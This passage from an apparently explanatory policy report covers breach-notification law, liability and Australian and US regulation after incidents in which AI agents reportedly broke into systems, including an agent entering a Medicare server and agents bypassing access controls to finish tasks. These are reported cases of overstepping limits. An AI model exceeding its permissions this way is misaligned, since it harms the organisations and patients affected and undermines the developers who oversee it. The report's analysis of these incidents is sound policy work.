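So the four weeks between discovery and notice would not have broken the 60-day limit. OpenAI could still have missed the deadline if reasonable diligence would have revealed the breach before 11 July. In its favour, the company had billions of runs to check and began searching only after the Hugging Face attack that month. But its own records contained the evidence from the start, and according to a New York Times report that Stone cites, employees had warned months before the attack that the company was not monitoring its tests properly. HIPAA also has a rule on being able to examine system activity, so a company handling patients' records would find it hard to defend never looking at its agent's logs.

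A notice sent within 60 days can still be too late, because the rule also forbids unreasonable delay. OpenAI wanted to finish its investigation first, which may be a weak reason for waiting under HIPAA. A business associate must identify affected patients "to the extent possible" and supply other details as they become available, so it can send a short warning before the investigation ends.

The hospital would then have its own deadline for telling its patients. If it learned of the breach from the email on 9 September, the deadline would be 8 November, 143 days after the agent opened their records. The hospital might have less time if the law treated OpenAI as its agent, in the legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf. OpenAI's knowledge would then count as the hospital's, and the deadline would be 10 October.

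According to Accountable's *45 CFR 164.404 Explained*, a hospital must tell the health department within 60 days if a breach affects 500 or more people. It must also tell prominent local media if the breach affects more than 500 residents of one state. If the breach affects fewer than 500 people, the hospital can wait until 60 days after the end of the year to tell the department, but it can't wait that long to tell the patients.

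Suppose OpenAI had no relationship with the hospital, and its agent broke into the hospital's server while looking for a spending figure. OpenAI would be neither a covered entity nor a business associate, so it would have no duty under HIPAA to tell anyone. The hospital would have to notify its patients, but only once it knew of the breach or should have known. If the intrusion left few traces on the server, patients might never find out unless OpenAI chose to report it.

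The same developer could be in both positions at once. A contract with a hospital in Ohio would require it to report breaches of that hospital's records, but would create no HIPAA duty towards a hospital in Texas whose systems its research agent entered by mistake.

### Should disclosure be a legal duty?

Stone (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* that AI companies are passing part of the cost of their research to the organisations their agents disturb. An agency can refuse to use AI agents and "still have to deal with the work" they create. Stone asked how much staff time the Medicare response took, whether it needed outside help and what other work had to wait, but nobody could say. One question about skin medicines led to the response, which would have taken 100 working days if ten people had spent two weeks on it.

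Some of this cost was for overdue maintenance, since Services Australia's portal had a serious flaw that the agency would have had to investigate and fix whoever found it. But an agency normally plans such work, and a security researcher would usually stop once the flaw was clear. Services Australia also had to find out what OpenAI's unsupervised agent had done on its server, which is a bigger job.

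Stone also points out that AI companies hold almost all the information an affected organization needs, which gives them power over the response and over any later argument about blame. He therefore wants the law to require disclosure. He adds that OpenAI had about 75 staff in Australia and had retained a lobbying firm there since July, so it could have reached a senior official by phone.

*Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which OpenAI published on 16 September, sets out which incidents the company will voluntarily report, how it will investigate them and what each report will contain. OpenAI published six reports with it, covering unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months. Stone gives the company some credit for this, and for pausing some work with its most capable models while it checks new controls.

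The framework should help researchers learn from these failures, and a company can start a voluntary system much faster than a parliament can pass a law. But OpenAI decides what to report, and it has an interest in avoiding embarrassment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* says the company promised the framework after confirming its role in another incident, in which agents filled a German wiki. Reuters had reported that OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki weeks earlier and said nothing. A public report also serves a different purpose from a private warning to the agency whose server has a security flaw.

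Some reporting rules are compulsory, but they fit these incidents badly. California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", which each state defines in its own law. LawAI, a legal research organisation, thinks it "far from clear" that even the Hugging Face attack qualified. That attack involved hundreds of agents, so one agent's visit to a statistics server is less likely to qualify. In Europe, OpenAI has signed a code of practice with deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web notes that the wiki incident fits neither category cleanly.

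A new duty would therefore need to define which incidents it covers, who must be told and when the deadline starts. If a law had required OpenAI to tell Services Australia within 72 hours of discovery, the agency would have heard by 14 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The law would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach, and a company might even look less carefully if finding an incident started a deadline. HIPAA deals with that problem by also treating a breach as discovered once a diligent company would have known about it.

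### Who would pay if an agent harmed a patient?

The question of who answers for an AI agent's mistakes in medicine is still mostly open. In July 2026, KFF built an episode of Kahn's podcast around three questions about AI in medicine: who makes the rules, who makes sure the technology gets it right, and "who answers when it doesn't?" Kahn's guest was Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford who helps run a programme that assesses AI tools before the university's hospitals use them.

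In the hypothetical example, the billing agent entered a wrong end date, and a woman missed her infusion as a result. If she became seriously ill, she could try to sue any of four parties.

| Party | The case against it | Its likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | It chose the agent, set its permissions and owed her proper care | It supervised the agent as carefully as other hospitals do |
| Vendor that sold the agent | Its product entered a wrong date without asking anyone | The hospital let the agent edit treatment dates when it didn't need to |
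| Developer of the underlying model | It sold a model that it knew could make such mistakes | Other companies decided how to use the model, and nobody could have predicted this injury |
| Clinician | They approved the change or should have noticed it | The agent acted alone and they never saw the change |

The hospital is the easiest party to sue because it owes the patient a direct duty. It probably can't avoid liability by arguing that the software is a separate person responsible for its own actions. Air Canada made a similar argument after its website's chatbot gave a passenger wrong advice about fares, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible. That was a small claim about a ticket, however, and a court would need to decide what counts as reasonable supervision of a hospital's AI agent.

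A clinician's liability depends on how the hospital sets up the agent. A doctor who approved the wrong date after a one-second glance has a weak defence. If the agent used a nurse's login, the nurse might be blamed for a change the agent made, so clinicians have good reason to insist that agents have their own accounts.

With some AI agents, there may be no clinician to hold liable. Utah is testing an agent that renews prescriptions, and Mello's commentary in JAMA Health Forum discusses the possible benefits and drawbacks. If such an agent renewed a dangerous prescription without a doctor's approval, the patient would have to bring any claim against the organisations behind it.

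The contract between the hospital and the vendor may settle which of them pays. If it limits the vendor's liability to $1 million and the patient wins $5 million from the hospital, the hospital can recover at most $1 million from the vendor. The contract doesn't bind the patient, who can still sue the vendor directly.

The model's developer is the hardest party to hold liable in the United States. A patient suing for negligence generally has to show that the harm was foreseeable, and a developer can argue that nobody could have predicted what its model would do in one hospital's billing system. Some legal scholars want courts to relax this requirement for injuries that autonomous agents cause. They argue that developers choose designs that favour accuracy and efficiency over predictability, so developers shouldn't benefit from that unpredictability.

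A good objection to this is that the hospital knows much more than the developer about its patients and about which permissions it gave the agent. If the developer always paid, hospitals would have less reason to keep those permissions tight. But the defence that nobody could have foreseen the harm is getting weaker, because after the published incidents of 2026, a developer would struggle to claim that it had no idea an agent might exceed its permission when something blocked its task.

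A hospital could also be in OpenAI's position. Alston & Bird (2026), an American law firm, warned after the Hugging Face attack that organisations could face unexpected legal exposure if their own agents break into someone else's system while pursuing a legitimate goal. If a hospital's billing agent bypassed an insurer's access controls, the insurer might sue the hospital, even though no employee had asked the agent to do so.

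The break-ins disclosed in July and August are a limited guide to how such a case would go because, as Lowenstein Sandler, another law firm, observes, none arose in ordinary commercial use. A court might judge a hospital's everyday use of a finished product quite differently. The Australian gym case did involve everyday use, but the damage was a lost place on a waiting list.

Several basic questions appear to be untested in court:

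- How closely must a hospital watch an agent to meet its duty of care?
- Can a patient treat an AI model as a defective product, or only as a poorly performed service?
- Does a company "intend" unauthorised access when its agent breaks in to finish an innocent task?
- Does reasonable diligence under HIPAA require a company to search its agents' logs for breaches?

The lawsuits against UnitedHealth and Humana may settle some points about insurers' use of predictive tools, but probably fewer about agents that act on their own. Patients can't sue under HIPAA, so a patient whose record leaked would need to rely on other laws, such as state privacy or negligence law.

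### What Australia is planning

On 25 September, the day after Albanese's announcement, The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported that a law enforcement response was possible. Several Australian AI experts called for OpenAI's prosecution. But by 10 November, the Guardian had reported that OpenAI would face no criminal penalties, according to Bot Mutiny. When reporters asked Albanese that day whether the company had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

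Intent would probably be hard to establish, because computer crime laws usually punish people who mean to get into a system without permission, and nobody at OpenAI is known to have meant to. The rapid review therefore recommended that officials consider a new "failure to prevent" offence. A company could commit it if a model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said there should never be an argument that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded".

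It is unclear whether the offence would have applied to OpenAI. The company ran the model without its full safeguards, which counts against it, but Albanese described the direct harm as minor. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable because the companies are too rich for fines to matter. The published recommendation mentions only the company.

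The recommendation on reporting is that the Australian government "consider" compulsory reports with a deadline, though the Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) presents mandatory reporting as settled. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendations create no new duty and set no start date.

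Ministers plan to introduce a law in 2027 that would create an AI safety regulator with power to impose "significant penalties". Companies might have to report incidents to the government quickly, keep security controls in place throughout development and allow independent checks of their models, which the AI Safety Institute, part of the industry department, would do. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, has asked where the government will find people capable of doing this work.

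The review also recommends that companies report near misses. It suggests protections for companies that report AI incidents, similar to Australia's existing limits on how the government may use information that organisations share about cyberattacks. These protections could encourage a company to report before it knows whether anything serious happened. But if they were too broad, a company might report an incident mainly to keep the details from being used against it.

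The government set up a taskforce after the breach. OpenAI announced a separate Australian taskforce when it apologised, to help prevent future attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). PM&C, the department that led the rapid review, recommends working with OpenAI's taskforce and exploring staff exchanges with leading AI companies. Officials would learn a lot from these companies, but the government would need to ensure that the exchanges did not make it less willing to punish them.

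### What US lawmakers are proposing

Congress is considering several bills on advanced AI, but none is law. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, is the most relevant to liability. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, as Transformer reported in December 2026 in *The strongest AI bills yet*. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies.

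Such a rule would help an organisation in Services Australia's position, which never chose to deal with the developer and so has no contract with it. It could also help the woman who lost her infusion, if courts counted a hospital's patient as a third party. She would still have to prove that the model's action caused her illness, and the hospital's logs would probably be her best evidence. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, so hospitals using agents now can't rely on the draft to settle who pays.
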